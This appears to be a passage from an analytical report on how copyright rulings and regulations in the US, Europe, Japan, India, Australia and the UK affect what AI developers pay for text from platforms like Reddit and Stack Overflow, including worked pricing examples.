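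Ross pointed out that it had taken only a tiny fraction of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court treated each headnote as a complete work. If a court applied the same reasoning to text from a crawl archive, a developer couldn't excuse copying one Stack Overflow answer by saying that it hadn't copied millions of others.

The point that copying is easy could also hurt developers, because openly licensed text is available. The Comma models were trained on such text and matched the models of 2023. A developer would answer that openly licensed text isn't enough to build a current model, and that would make the copying necessary as well as easy.

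The part about purpose is the hardest to apply. A chatbot that explains a Python error does the same job as the forum answer it learned from, but it can also draft a wedding speech. The case resembles Ross if the judge considers only the Python answer, but not if the judge considers everything the model can do. Grounding is closer to Ross than training is, because the product finds existing text to answer a question that the text already answered.

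### The two rulings on books

In Bartz v. Anthropic, three authors sued over the books used to train Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. It later bought print books in bulk, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

In June 2025, Judge Alsup, who also decided X v. Bright Data, ruled that Anthropic's training was highly transformative and a fair use. He compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce too many competing books. He also found it fair use to scan the books Anthropic had bought. But Anthropic had kept pirated copies in a permanent general library, and he held that training didn't excuse this separate use.

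Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026 and that Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covers only past copying, so it does not license Anthropic to train on the books in future. Because the case settled, no appeals court will review Alsup's reasoning in it.

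The size of the settlement can mislead anyone trying to price web text. Anthropic had already won the argument over whether it could train on the books, and it paid because of how it got them. A developer that used only open web pages would read Alsup's opinion as a reason to pay less for legal protection.

Two days after that opinion, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in Kadrey v. Meta, a suit by thirteen authors over the training of Meta's Llama models. He also found the training highly transformative, but he thought it would still be illegal in many cases. His reason was that a model can produce endless competing works and so reduce sales of the originals, a harm he called market dilution. Meta won because the authors presented hardly any evidence of this harm, and the ruling covered only the thirteen plaintiffs.

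Meta's behaviour before the lawsuit is good evidence for the substitution argument. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences. Negotiations were slow, and it dropped them after deciding to use a pirate library instead.

The dilution theory would be hard to apply to forum posts. Stack Overflow's activity fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, which looks like the harm Chhabria had in mind. But the people who wrote the answers weren't selling them, so they lost no sales. Stack Overflow lost visitors and possibly revenue, but it doesn't own the copyright in the answers.

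### The Times and 10.8 million works

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that it had copied millions of articles to build ChatGPT. The news publishers in the combined case now assert rights in 10.8 million works and want damages for each article, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

US law lets an owner who registered a work in time claim statutory damages without proving any loss. These usually range from $750 to $30,000 a work, and can reach $150,000 if the infringer acted wilfully. At the minimum, 10.8 million works would come to $8.1 billion, more than five times the Anthropic settlement. The total could be far lower, because the judge might count a whole day's newspaper as one work. OpenAI says two orders have already narrowed the claims.

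Microsoft asked in September 2026 for a judgment that training on books and news is fair use, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*. The publishers asked the judge to refuse. They argued that the companies want to freely copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

The Justice Department told the court that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose AI developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. On October 30, OpenAI published excerpts from this filing and 19 others that support it, including one from the economist Gans. Rijo points out that OpenAI's post mentions none of the opposing filings.

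It also leaves out the Wikimedia Foundation, which asked to file a brief supporting neither party. Wikimedia thinks that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not.

If the judge agreed with Wikimedia, developers would value the legal protection in a training licence less and the protection in a grounding licence more. They would have a legal as well as a practical reason to pay for grounding, and old posts would lose value relative to new ones.

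### Does a lost licence fee count as harm?

The insurance view is circular because of the fourth fair use factor, market harm. Copyright owners count an unpaid licence fee as harm, but developers answer that they owe a fee only if the use is unfair. If courts counted the fee anyway, owners would win this factor every time, because anyone who relies on fair use has not paid it.

Judges and officials have given different answers:

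| | Does a lost AI training fee count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trial judge in Ross, February 2025 | Yes | Harm to a potential market for training data is enough |
| US Copyright Office, May 2025 | Yes, where licences are available or likely to be | Owners lose income from a market that works |
| Alsup in Bartz, June 2025 | No | Copyright law doesn't entitle authors to that market |
| Chhabria in Kadrey, June 2025 | No | The argument is circular when the use is transformative |
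| Third Circuit in Ross, September 2026 | Apparently yes | A market for licensing headnotes to train AI is developing |

The trial judge in Ross didn't think it mattered whether Thomson Reuters had used the headnotes to train its own tools (Ballard Spahr, 2025). On appeal, Ross argued that there was no market for headnotes as AI training data because it was the only company that had ever used them that way. Thomson Reuters pointed to the money Ross had paid LegalEase after failing to get a licence, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.

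Mills quotes the appeals court as finding that this market "is rapidly developing", and concludes that training isn't fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That overstates the decision, because the court's summary of its holding relies on the similar purpose and the direct competition with Westlaw, and many other cases would lack one or the other.

The Copyright Office concluded in a pre-publication report on AI training, released in May 2025, that the fourth factor weighs against unlicensed copying where developers can get licences that meet their needs. It said that where the obstacles to licensing are too great, there is no working market to harm, and the factor may favour the developer. President Trump dismissed the head of the Office the day after the report came out. Courts may find the report persuasive but don't have to follow it, and the Justice Department's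 filing in the Times case now gives them a government view friendlier to developers.

Courts can avoid this circular reasoning by looking first at the purpose of the copying. The federal appeals court for New York, the Second Circuit, did this in two cases. In 1994 it ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles for their files. The court counted the publishers' lost fees against Texaco because the copying added nothing new and a central agency already sold permission to photocopy. In 2006 it ruled for a publisher that had printed small images of Grateful Dead concert posters in a history of the band. That use was transformative, so the lost fees didn't count against the publisher.

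Both precedents bind the judge in the Times case. He must ignore the lost fees under the poster case if he finds training transformative, and otherwise count them under the Texaco case, at least where a market exists or is likely to develop. Looking at purpose first would also reconcile most of the rulings in the table. Alsup and Chhabria found the use highly transformative and excluded the fees, while the judges in Ross found it barely transformative, if at all.

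Rights holders can object that this gives the first factor too much weight, because a use can be somewhat transformative and still replace a sale. By 2026 developers had signed dozens of licences for text, so the lost income is no longer hypothetical.

### Contracts as evidence

Under the Copyright Office's approach, each new licence makes it easier to show that a licensing market exists. OpenAI has bought text from Reddit and several news publishers. The Times licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025, reportedly for $20 million to $25 million a year. The publishers can use these deals to argue that AI companies can pay and that OpenAI often does.

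The deals are weaker evidence of a market for permission to copy than they seem, because a fee may pay for something else. Wikimedia Enterprise's customers, for example, already have permission to reuse the text, and Reddit's contract with OpenAI covers more than posts. To show that such a market exists, a lawyer would have to separate the price of permission from the rest of the fee, which is difficult if the contract states only a total.

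The Second Circuit has also held that a company's willingness to pay for a licence doesn't stop it from relying on fair use. In the poster case, the publisher had asked for a licence but failed to agree on a price. If asking for a licence ruled out fair use, a cautious developer would have a reason not to negotiate.

Federal rules of evidence generally bar lawyers from using a settlement to prove that a disputed claim was valid or how much it was worth. The $3,000 a book that Anthropic agreed to pay in a settlement will influence negotiations, but it shouldn't count as much in court as a contract two companies signed with no lawsuit between them.

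Under these rules, a developer that expects to rely on fair use has a reason to describe a deal as payment for access, technical support or a partnership. That wording also suits Reddit, which has no copyright to sell.

### Pirated, paywalled and open pages

The rulings on books depended partly on where the copies came from. Alsup treated the downloading of pirated books as a separate act that needed its own justification. Chhabria thought a judge should consider the downloading together with the training it was for, though he left open a claim that Meta had also shared pirated files while downloading them. The Copyright Office took a middle position, saying that knowingly using pirated or illegally accessed works counts against the developer but doesn't decide the case.

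Paywalled pages are harder to classify because publishers' own servers sent subscriber-only articles to Common Crawl. A developer who knew this might look less innocent than one who didn't.

The Ross case gives some idea of how a court might react to deceptive access. Ross's staff tried to get into Westlaw with a law-firm investor's login, and one employee used a student account while hiding where he worked. The Third Circuit said this counted against Ross to whatever extent good faith still matters. The Second Circuit gave bad faith little weight in a 2004 case about the self-improvement company NXIVM. Critics had obtained the company's course manual from a former student who had promised to keep it secret, but the court still considered their use of excerpts fair.

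The penalty for taking text from behind a login may depend on where the owner sues. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, alleging that it copied their work, broke their terms of service and bypassed technical protections. Claims about how a developer obtained text could succeed even where training on it is fair use.

Most archived forum threads come from open pages that the server sent to anyone who requested them, so a developer can defend how it got them more easily than Anthropic could defend how it got its pirated books. But sending a page to a reader doesn't give the reader permission to keep it and train on it. In 2013 a federal judge in New York ruled against Meltwater, a news-monitoring service that had crawled websites and sold excerpts from Associated Press articles to its clients. Meltwater argued that the sites had consented because their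 robots.txt files didn't refuse its crawler. The judge rejected that argument and found that Meltwater's copying was not fair use.

Meltwater sold excerpts from the articles, so the case is a better guide to grounding than to training. A developer that trained on open pages would rely on the argument that succeeded in Bartz and Kadrey, and could add that it took the pages from a public source. Reddit's login plan would weaken the second argument for new posts.

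### Liability for archived copies

Under US law, a developer that takes pages from Common Crawl is still responsible for the copies it makes. Downloading the archive makes a new copy, and so does preparing the text for training. Not knowing that a work is protected is no defence, though it can reduce the damages.

Common Crawl also can't give developers permission to use the pages it collected, because it didn't buy rights from their authors. Its terms can only govern how people use its service. A commercial supplier might promise to cover a customer's legal costs, but a nonprofit as small as Common Crawl couldn't honour such a promise in a case worth billions.

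The Third Circuit's decision offers a limited comparison. LegalEase and its subcontractor did the copying, but Ross did not challenge the finding that it was responsible for their copying, so the court didn't have to decide when a company is responsible for a supplier's copying. A developer who downloads the archive is in a weaker position because it makes copies itself.

An archive can be liable as well. In 2024 the Second Circuit held that it wasn't fair use for the Internet Archive to scan printed books and lend the scans for free, even though the Internet Archive is a nonprofit. Common Crawl would argue that it supplies pages for computers to analyse and that few people would search a multi-terabyte file to read a news story, but a publisher would reply that the file still contains the whole story and anyone can extract it.

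Publishers have more to gain by suing OpenAI than Common Crawl, because OpenAI has more money. The New York Times cited Common Crawl's copies of its pages in its complaint but sued OpenAI and Microsoft. MLex's *Questions about little-known US web scraper could mean increased legal scrutiny* suggests that the archive's role could still attract attention. A court order against Common Crawl could stop it from distributing some pages, which would make the free archive less useful to anyone who hadn't already downloaded them.

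### Rulings in Europe

Two European courts ruled in the same month of 2025 on whether an AI model contains copies of its training data, and they disagreed.

In the first case, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It then argued that the finished model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. On November 4, the High Court rejected this argument because the model doesn't store the photographs. Getty won only some trademark claims over images that reproduced its watermarks. It later received permission to appeal on whether the model is an infringing copy.

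A week later, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, in a suit against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The court found that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this counted as copying, even though the models store the words only as numbers. It held that the exception for text and data mining covers analysing works but not keeping a lasting copy inside the model. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because users had asked only simple questions. The judgment was open to appeal.

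Models are more likely to memorise a hit song than most forum posts, because a famous lyric appears on thousands of pages and a typical Reddit comment on one or two. The German decision is therefore less useful to the average Reddit user than to a songwriter. It may matter more for Stack Overflow, because people have copied its popular answers into many other sites and programs. If a model that has memorised an answer contains a copy of it, the share-alike terms on that answer become harder to ignore. A contract with Stack Overflow would then be worth more, if the rights the company gets from its users are broad enough to settle whether those terms apply.

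The location of training, which caused trouble for Getty, also limits how much any one country's courts can affect the price. A developer can train a model where the law is more favourable and sell it elsewhere. Under the London judgment, it would not be liable in the UK just for offering the model there, but under the Munich judgment it could be liable in Germany for the copies inside the model.

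A third European case involves a dataset builder. LAION, a German nonprofit, made a free list of links to nearly six billion images, with descriptions, for training image generators. It found the links in Common Crawl's archive, then downloaded each picture to check that the description matched. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION over one of his pictures, which came from a stock agency whose website prohibited automated copying.

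A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under an exception for scientific research. A higher court in the city upheld the result in December 2025. It also relied on the general exception for text and data mining, because a photo agency had stated its objection in ordinary language that software of the time couldn't be expected to read. The higher court allowed a further appeal to Germany's highest civil court.

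The decision helps dataset makers, but it doesn't cover everything Common Crawl does. LAION published links and descriptions and deleted the pictures, while Common Crawl distributes the pages themselves. The courts also didn't decide whether a company may use LAION's list to train a commercial model. Even if a free archive is legal to build, developers who use it could still face copyright claims.

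The Court of Justice of the European Union received its first major case on chatbots in April 2025, when a Hungarian court referred Like Company v. Google. Like Company publishes news websites, and Google's chatbot had summarised one of its articles at a user's request. The Hungarian court asked whether such an answer communicates the publisher's text to the public, whether training a chatbot counts as reproduction, and whether the exception for text and data mining covers that training. It also asked whether the company that runs a chatbot is responsible when a user's question leads the chatbot to reproduce an article.

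The EU Court of Justice's interpretations bind national courts in all 27 member states, so they can affect prices much more than a judgment from Munich or Hamburg. The questions in Like Company about chatbot answers are the most relevant to grounding. But the case relies partly on an EU right for press publishers, which Reddit and Stack Overflow can't claim for their users' posts.

### Who would gain from a ruling for authors

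If courts decided that training on forum posts without permission is illegal, the right to object would belong to the people who wrote the posts. Reddit couldn't sue in their place, because it has only a non-exclusive licence and US law lets only the owner of an exclusive right sue for infringement.

Most of those users would still get nothing, because hardly anyone registers a forum post with the Copyright Office. An American has to register a work before suing, and can claim the fixed damages only if they registered it in time. The Office offers a cheaper group registration, at $65 for up to 50 short online works, but each work must be at least 50 words long, which excludes many comments.

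Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million files, but its settlement paid for only about 480,000 books. Duplicates account for part of the difference. The class also excluded books whose owners hadn't registered their copyrights in time. The same rule would exclude almost everyone from a class of Reddit users.

The posts of users who did qualify might be worth very little. Reddit seems to earn about $175 million a year from licensing, or about two thirds of a cent for each of its 27 billion posts and comments. If the money were divided equally, somebody who had written 1,000 of them would be owed around $6.50 a year, less than the paperwork would cost. A medical specialist whose answers trained a health chatbot could argue for more, but would have to prove that the answers were unusually valuable.

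A ruling for authors could also make nobody richer, because a developer might respond by filtering out posts whose authors it couldn't identify, or by training only on text in the public domain or under open licences. The writers would receive no money, and the model would lose whatever it could have learned from their posts.

A ruling in favour of authors could benefit Reddit more than its users. A developer that needed permission couldn't track down millions of anonymous users, but Reddit's terms already let it pass on their permission. Reddit could offer billions of posts in one contract and keep the whole fee, even though it wrote none of the text.

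How much more Reddit could charge depends on whether developers would fear lawsuits from its users enough to want that permission. In the earlier example, doubling the chance of losing in court added only $400,000 to the price of the forum's licence because the users were very unlikely to sue. The increase would be larger if a law firm found a way to bring claims for many users at once.

Reddit might gain more from lawsuits brought by others. The most a developer would pay for licensed text starts with how much more that text is worth than the best free text. Suppose a developer values its model at $100 million with Reddit's posts and $80 million with only free web pages (these figures are also invented). If a ruling for newspapers and bloggers forced the developer to drop most of those pages, the model without Reddit's posts might be worth $60 million. If the risk from Reddit's own users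 stayed the same, the most the developer would pay for Reddit's text could rise from $20 million to as much as $40 million.

That increase depends on Reddit's posts being just as useful without the rest of the web, and on the developer still being able to afford them. A company that owed money to thousands of publishers might cut its other spending, and a smaller one might stop training models. Reddit's data could then be more valuable but have fewer buyers, and Reddit already has few large customers.

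A copyright ruling in favor of AI developers would hurt Reddit less than the Times. Very little of what Reddit charges for its data seems to depend on copyright, and its suit against Anthropic doesn't rely on copyright. Reddit would still have new posts that a developer couldn't easily get elsewhere. The Times would lose its main legal reason for charging for articles that OpenAI has already copied.

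## How regulation could raise or lower the price

Governments can change the price of a data licence without waiting for the courts. They can let authors object to AI training, permit it outright or set a fee for it, and each choice affects what a developer will pay for protection from lawsuits. Competition regulators can make it easier for a platform to refuse a buyer, and privacy law affects what it costs a platform to supply users' posts.

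| Rule or proposal | Position in early December 2026 | Effect on the price |
|---|---|---|
| EU right to object to data mining | In force | Raises the ceiling for text whose owners object |
| EU training-data summaries | Enforceable since August 2026 | Could raise the ceiling by making lawsuits likelier |
| UK copyright reform | No option chosen | None yet |
| Australian licensing proposals | No bill published by November | Would lower the ceiling |
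| Japan's exception for data analysis | In force since 2019 | Lowers the ceiling, with a possible exception for paid APIs |
| India's compulsory licence | Proposal only | Would lower the ceiling but pay registered authors |
| UK rule on Google's AI | Mostly in force since early December | Raises both the ceiling and the floor |
| EU investigation of Google | Opened December 2025 | Could do the same across the EU |
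| Privacy and consumer law | In force | Raises the cost of supply and can move the ceiling either way |

### Europe's right to object

The text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including a company, copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer. The exception does not apply if the rights holder has objected "in an appropriate manner", which for web pages means in a form that software can read.

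In the EU, a developer doesn't need a licence to train on a page whose owner hasn't objected, but training on a page whose owner has objected may infringe copyright. The legal protection a licence provides is therefore worth paying for only if the owner has objected. Platforms can object for free by adding a line to robots.txt, so every platform that sells its text has a reason to do so.

But the right to object belongs to the copyright owner, and on Reddit that is the user who wrote the post. The directive doesn't settle whether a platform with a non-exclusive licence can object for its users. Reddit could ask users to authorise it to do so in the user agreement. Stack Overflow has a harder problem, because its users have already given everyone permission to reuse their posts under a Creative Commons licence. A developer that meets the licence's conditions doesn't need the exception.

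The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, makes copyright holders' objections harder to ignore. Since August 2025, companies that release a new general-purpose model in the EU have needed a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect these objections. The Act's preamble extends this to models trained outside the EU, which would stop developers from avoiding the rule by training elsewhere. But a preamble helps courts interpret a law and creates no duty by itself.

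OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Companies that accept the copyright chapter promise that their own crawlers, and any run on their behalf, will obey robots.txt. An earlier draft also asked them to enquire about datasets they got from others, but the final code does not. A developer can therefore keep its promise and still download an archive containing pages that robots.txt bars its crawlers from collecting.

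### What developers must disclose

The AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained on. The Commission's template asks for more detail about some sources than others:

| Source of text | What the summary must include |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one (over 3% of the public data of that type) and a general description of the rest |
| Pages the developer scraped | The names of its crawlers, the dates of collection, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken |
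| Licensed data | Whether the developer has licences and for what type of content, but not who sold them |

Most web domains are tiny, so Reddit would almost certainly be in the top 10% of domains for any developer that scraped it heavily. A developer that got the same threads from Common Crawl would only have to name Common Crawl. Stack Overflow also can't use the summary to check whether a former partner has retrained its models without the licensed data, because developers don't have to name the companies that sold them text.

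Disclosure rules could raise the price of legal protection by making lawsuits more likely. In the earlier example, protection from lawsuits by a forum's users was worth only $400,000 because there was a 2% chance they would sue. If a published list of scraped sites raised that chance to 10%, protection would be worth $2 million.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of early December, it doesn't appear to have fined anyone over the copyright policy or the summary. Developers also have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before August 2025, so the rule has had little time to affect prices.

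### Who should obey an objection

In comments on the UK government's plans, Common Crawl (2024) argues that the law should protect archives that copy public pages and make those who train AI responsible for respecting opt-outs. It distinguishes the "point of ingestion", where a crawler copies a page, from the "point of application", where somebody uses the copy, and wants opt-outs enforced at the point of application, perhaps through a registry.

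Common Crawl bases its argument partly on the archive's other users, who track public health, improve machine translation and study misinformation. If it deletes a page because the owner dislikes AI, those researchers lose the page too. Common Crawl accepts robots.txt as a way to object, but it doesn't want to have to search every site's terms of service for objections. It also suggests charging a fee when a company makes money from an AI product.

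The proposal could protect authors better than deletion in one respect, because a rule for developers could apply to every copy of a page, including those in C4 and FineWeb. If the rule worked, a developer could no longer use an archived Reddit thread from 2015 after Reddit's users had validly objected. Reddit's old posts would then be worth more to a buyer, because the free copy would no longer be a lawful substitute.

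A publisher's objection is hard to enforce because anyone can download a web archive and pass it on. The publisher can check whether one archive has removed its pages, but it can't inspect the training data of every company with a copy. Filtering out the websites that object also misses text that someone has pasted into another site. The training data summaries required by the EU don't help much, since a developer needn't list the domains inside a public dataset or prove that it filtered them.

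British publishers similarly warned the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, that Google could get around their refusals by using open datasets, some of doubtful legality. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) bars Google from getting withheld content in other ways, such as paying someone else to crawl a site, but still lets it use open datasets. The CMA reasoned that these datasets give Google no special advantage because they are available to everyone. That makes sense for competition policy, but the requirement leaves Common Crawl available as a substitute for a licence.

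### Undecided in London and Canberra

UK law has an exception for text and data mining, but only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a commercial exception with an opt-out, much like the EU's. It dropped this as its preferred option on March 18, 2026, and hasn't replaced it.

The chair of a parliamentary committee complained in an October letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), that the government had yet to set out what regulatory action it would take. She also asked which minister was now responsible and what the government was doing to support collective licensing. Phelan's petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a legal duty to disclose training data. The government replied in August that it would look at best practice on disclosure as part of a wider review. Nothing in the letter or the government's reply gives developers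 a new reason to buy a licence.

Australia seemed to have made its decision in October 2025, when the government ruled out a text and data mining exception and began to consider paid collective licensing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australia Explores Copyright Law Changes to Meet AI Challenges* (2025). In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no company should train AI on Australian work "without the artist's control", according to AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026).

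Two months later, a senator made public confidential proposals that would allow training by default. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two options. Under one, a developer that had signed deals with enough rights companies could train on any unprotected Australian material. Under the other, a developer would sign with collecting societies, whose licences would also cover non-members in the same industry. Under both, creators who wanted to refuse would have to "digitally protect" their work.

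The option based on a number of deals would be particularly bad for sellers. Suppose a developer needs ten deals to qualify. The tenth could be worth millions, but the developer would then have no legal reason to sign an eleventh. Each rights company would know this and might accept a low price to be among the ten. A contract with Reddit also might not count, because Reddit doesn't own its users' posts.

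The effect on Reddit would depend largely on what counts as digital protection. If a login wall qualified, Reddit's plan to make most users sign in would keep its new posts out of the scheme. But old threads on open pages would probably be included, and developers would have little reason to pay Reddit for them.

In a joint letter to Albanese published by the News/Media Alliance (2026), rights holders said the proposals would destroy the growing market for voluntary licences and that European experience shows opt-outs don't work in practice. The signatories earn money from such licences, but their prediction is plausible for any text that developers can already copy. A former head of Australia's competition regulator also urged a rethink and warned of a constitutional challenge, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms*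 (2026). The challenge would most likely rest on the constitution's requirement that the federal government provide "just terms" when it acquires property.

The government had released no draft law by November 2, when the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) sent its own letter. AI companies also have some bargaining power because they can train models in another country. An OpenAI executive reportedly said the company wasn't ready to discuss training in Australia until the copyright problem was solved. AdNews' *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement* (2026) reports that Anthropic was said to be offering a pool of money for content in return for a simple way to make deals.

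### Japan's broad exception

Japan went much further than the EU. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let anyone, including companies, copy a work for data analysis or for another purpose that doesn't involve enjoying what the work expresses. Authors have no general right to opt out, but the exception doesn't apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

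For most training in Japan, then, a developer has little legal risk to insure against. In the worked example, a rule that removed all legal risk would cut the price ceiling from $52 million to $22 million. The platform would refuse to sell, because that is well below its $40 million floor.

But 2024 guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs could help platforms like Reddit and Stack Overflow sell their data. It gives the example of a website that shows articles to readers and also sells an API with the same material organised for data analysis. If a developer copies the articles from the web pages to avoid paying for the API, the copying may fall outside the exception if it reproduces the creative structure of the database. A platform could own the copyright in that structure even though its users own the posts.

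That protection is narrow, because it covers only databases whose makers were creative in selecting or organising the information. Listing every post by date probably wouldn't qualify. The guidance also isn't binding on Japanese courts. Still, it favours platforms that offer a paid feed, because having one helps to show that scraping does harm.

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act is a weaker defence for grounding, in which a chatbot fetches text to answer a question, than for training. The article covers only uses whose purpose is not enjoyment of what the author expressed, and a reader may well enjoy a post whose wording the chatbot repeats. Another article permits minor quotation in search results, but a long extract could exceed that limit. Japan's law therefore lowers the price of text for training more than the price of text for answers.

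### India's compulsory licence

In December 2025, an expert committee set up by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a compulsory licence for AI training. Developers could use any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, and its owner couldn't refuse. In return, developers would pay royalties based on their revenue to a new central body, which would distribute the money. Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) reports that authors would have to register their works to receive a share.

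The committee rejected both free data mining and voluntary licensing, according to the IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI copyright licensing one nation one license one payment framework* (2025). It favoured a compulsory licence so that developers could get broad, representative data without negotiating with every owner. Developers would owe royalties only once they started selling their products. Common Crawl's suggested fee on AI products would work in much the same way.

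A statutory licence could pay authors while taking away most of what a platform sells. The statute would already give the developer permission to use the posts, so the developer wouldn't pay Reddit to avoid a lawsuit. In the worked example, the ceiling would fall to $22 million, just as it would if copying were free.

The royalty wouldn't make up the difference for Reddit. If the government set the rate at 1%, the developer would owe $5 million on $500 million of Indian revenue, whether it trained on every Reddit post or none. The money would go to registered authors through the central body. Reddit might have no claim to a share, and few users would bother to register a forum post.

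A committee would set the royalty rate for everyone, so Reddit could not hold out for a higher fee. It also could not give one developer permission that others lacked. The committee might choose a generous rate, but it would have to do so without knowing what buyers and sellers would have agreed on themselves.

India's plan would give AI developers a compulsory licence only for text they access lawfully, which limits the damage to platforms. The licence doesn't obviously require Reddit to let a crawler through its login wall or to deliver posts in a sorted feed, so Reddit could keep charging for new posts. The plan would hurt platforms most where their text is already on an open page or in an archive.

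The proposal also faces opposition and delay. Nasscom, a technology industry association on the committee, dissented and asked for a copyright exception for data mining, with an opt-out for rights holders, according to Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India*. The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the committee had not yet prepared it.

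In July, a Delhi High Court judge refused to stop OpenAI from training on a news agency's articles, finding provisionally that the law already allows it. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the judge thought requiring licences from many sources would make language models economically unviable. A blanket licence would replace many separate deals, but developers have little reason to support one while a court lets them train for free.

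### Refusing Google's AI without leaving its search

Competition law provides the strongest new help for platforms. Google uses the same crawler for ordinary search and AI answers, so sites have been unable to fully withhold their pages from AI answers without hurting their place in search results. On June 3, 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to give websites a way to withhold their pages from AI answers in the UK without that penalty.

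The order applies to anyone who publishes on the web, including Reddit and Stack Overflow as well as newspapers. Publishers can refuse to let Google use their pages for training or grounding, both in its search features and in products such as Gemini. Google may not lower a site's search ranking for refusing, in the UK or elsewhere, but it doesn't have to remove text from models already trained on it.

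Most of the order took effect after six months, at the start of December. Google has until March 2027 to let sites withhold individual pages from AI answers. The order covers websites from any country, but it applies only to what Google's AI shows users in the UK.

Suppose Google earns $100 million a year by using a platform's posts in its AI answers, and the platform loses $30 million a year in advertising as a result. Blocking Google's crawler would cost the platform $400 million worth of search visits, so the platform won't block it. Google can then use the public posts for free and would only need to pay for the convenience of the platform's data feed.

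Under the new rule, the platform can refuse to let Google use its posts for AI and still get visits from Google search. Google should then be willing to pay up to $100 million for the posts, and the platform should want at least $30 million. If they bargain equally well, they settle at the midpoint, $65 million.

But the platform may not get all its readers back by refusing, because Google could write a similar answer from other sites. If the platform would lose $25 million of advertising even if it refused, only $5 million of its loss depends on the deal, and the settlement falls to $52.5 million. The price could fall much further if the other sites made Google's answers nearly as good without the platform's text.

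Some publishers told the CMA that AI Overviews are now so prominent that they won't dare to opt out. Google was concerned that sites would accept grounding to keep their traffic but refuse to help train the models behind it. The CMA rejected calls for separate controls for each AI feature, partly because more choices would make the system harder to use. It also decided not to make Google run separate crawlers for search and AI, which it thought would cost more without working better.

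The order doesn't set a price or require Google to pay. The CMA says it gives publishers "stronger bargaining power" and has not ruled out further measures on fair payment. One research group objected that Google would need consent for grounding while its AI rivals faced only ordinary copyright law. This difference could weaken Reddit's position with other buyers if OpenAI could still fetch public posts that Google had to leave out.

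Google must also give websites clear, detailed figures on how people engage with their pages in AI answers. Google now knows more than Reddit about what Reddit's posts are worth, and these figures could narrow that gap.

The controls could also help show whether AI answers reduce visits to Reddit. The order lets sites withhold whole directories, and Reddit keeps each forum in its own directory. Reddit could therefore withhold a random half of its forums from AI answers in the UK and compare their visits from search with those of the other half. Google might replace a missing thread with one from another Reddit forum, which would make the result less clear, but the comparison would still be better evidence than anything Google or Reddit has published.

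In December 2025, the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into whether Google uses publishers' pages in AI answers without fair payment or a real chance to refuse. In June 2026, the CMA still listed the case among developments to watch. An order covering the EU would reach far more users than the British one. For now, the Commission's code of practice only encourages search companies to make sure that objecting to AI training doesn't harm a site's place in search.

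### Users' consent to the sale

A platform also needs the right to sell what its users wrote. In March 2024, shortly before it went public, Reddit disclosed that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened an inquiry into its sale and sharing of users' posts for AI training. Reddit said it didn't believe it had engaged in any unfair or deceptive practice. The FTC doesn't appear to have announced a result.

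The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so a case could depend on what users understood when they posted. Reddit's terms let it pass users' posts on to other companies, which is a good defence if users agreed to those terms freely, but a weaker one if a user described an illness in 2012 without imagining that the post could train a chatbot. In February 2024 the FTC warned companies that quietly changing their terms to allow AI uses of old data could be unfair or deceptive.

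The FTC has sometimes made companies delete models as well as data. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. That order applied to the company that had misled its users, and it isn't clear that the FTC could do the same to an innocent buyer. A cautious buyer would still want Reddit to promise that it had permission to sell the posts and to cover any resulting costs if it didn't. Without such a promise, the licence removes less legal risk, so it is worth less.

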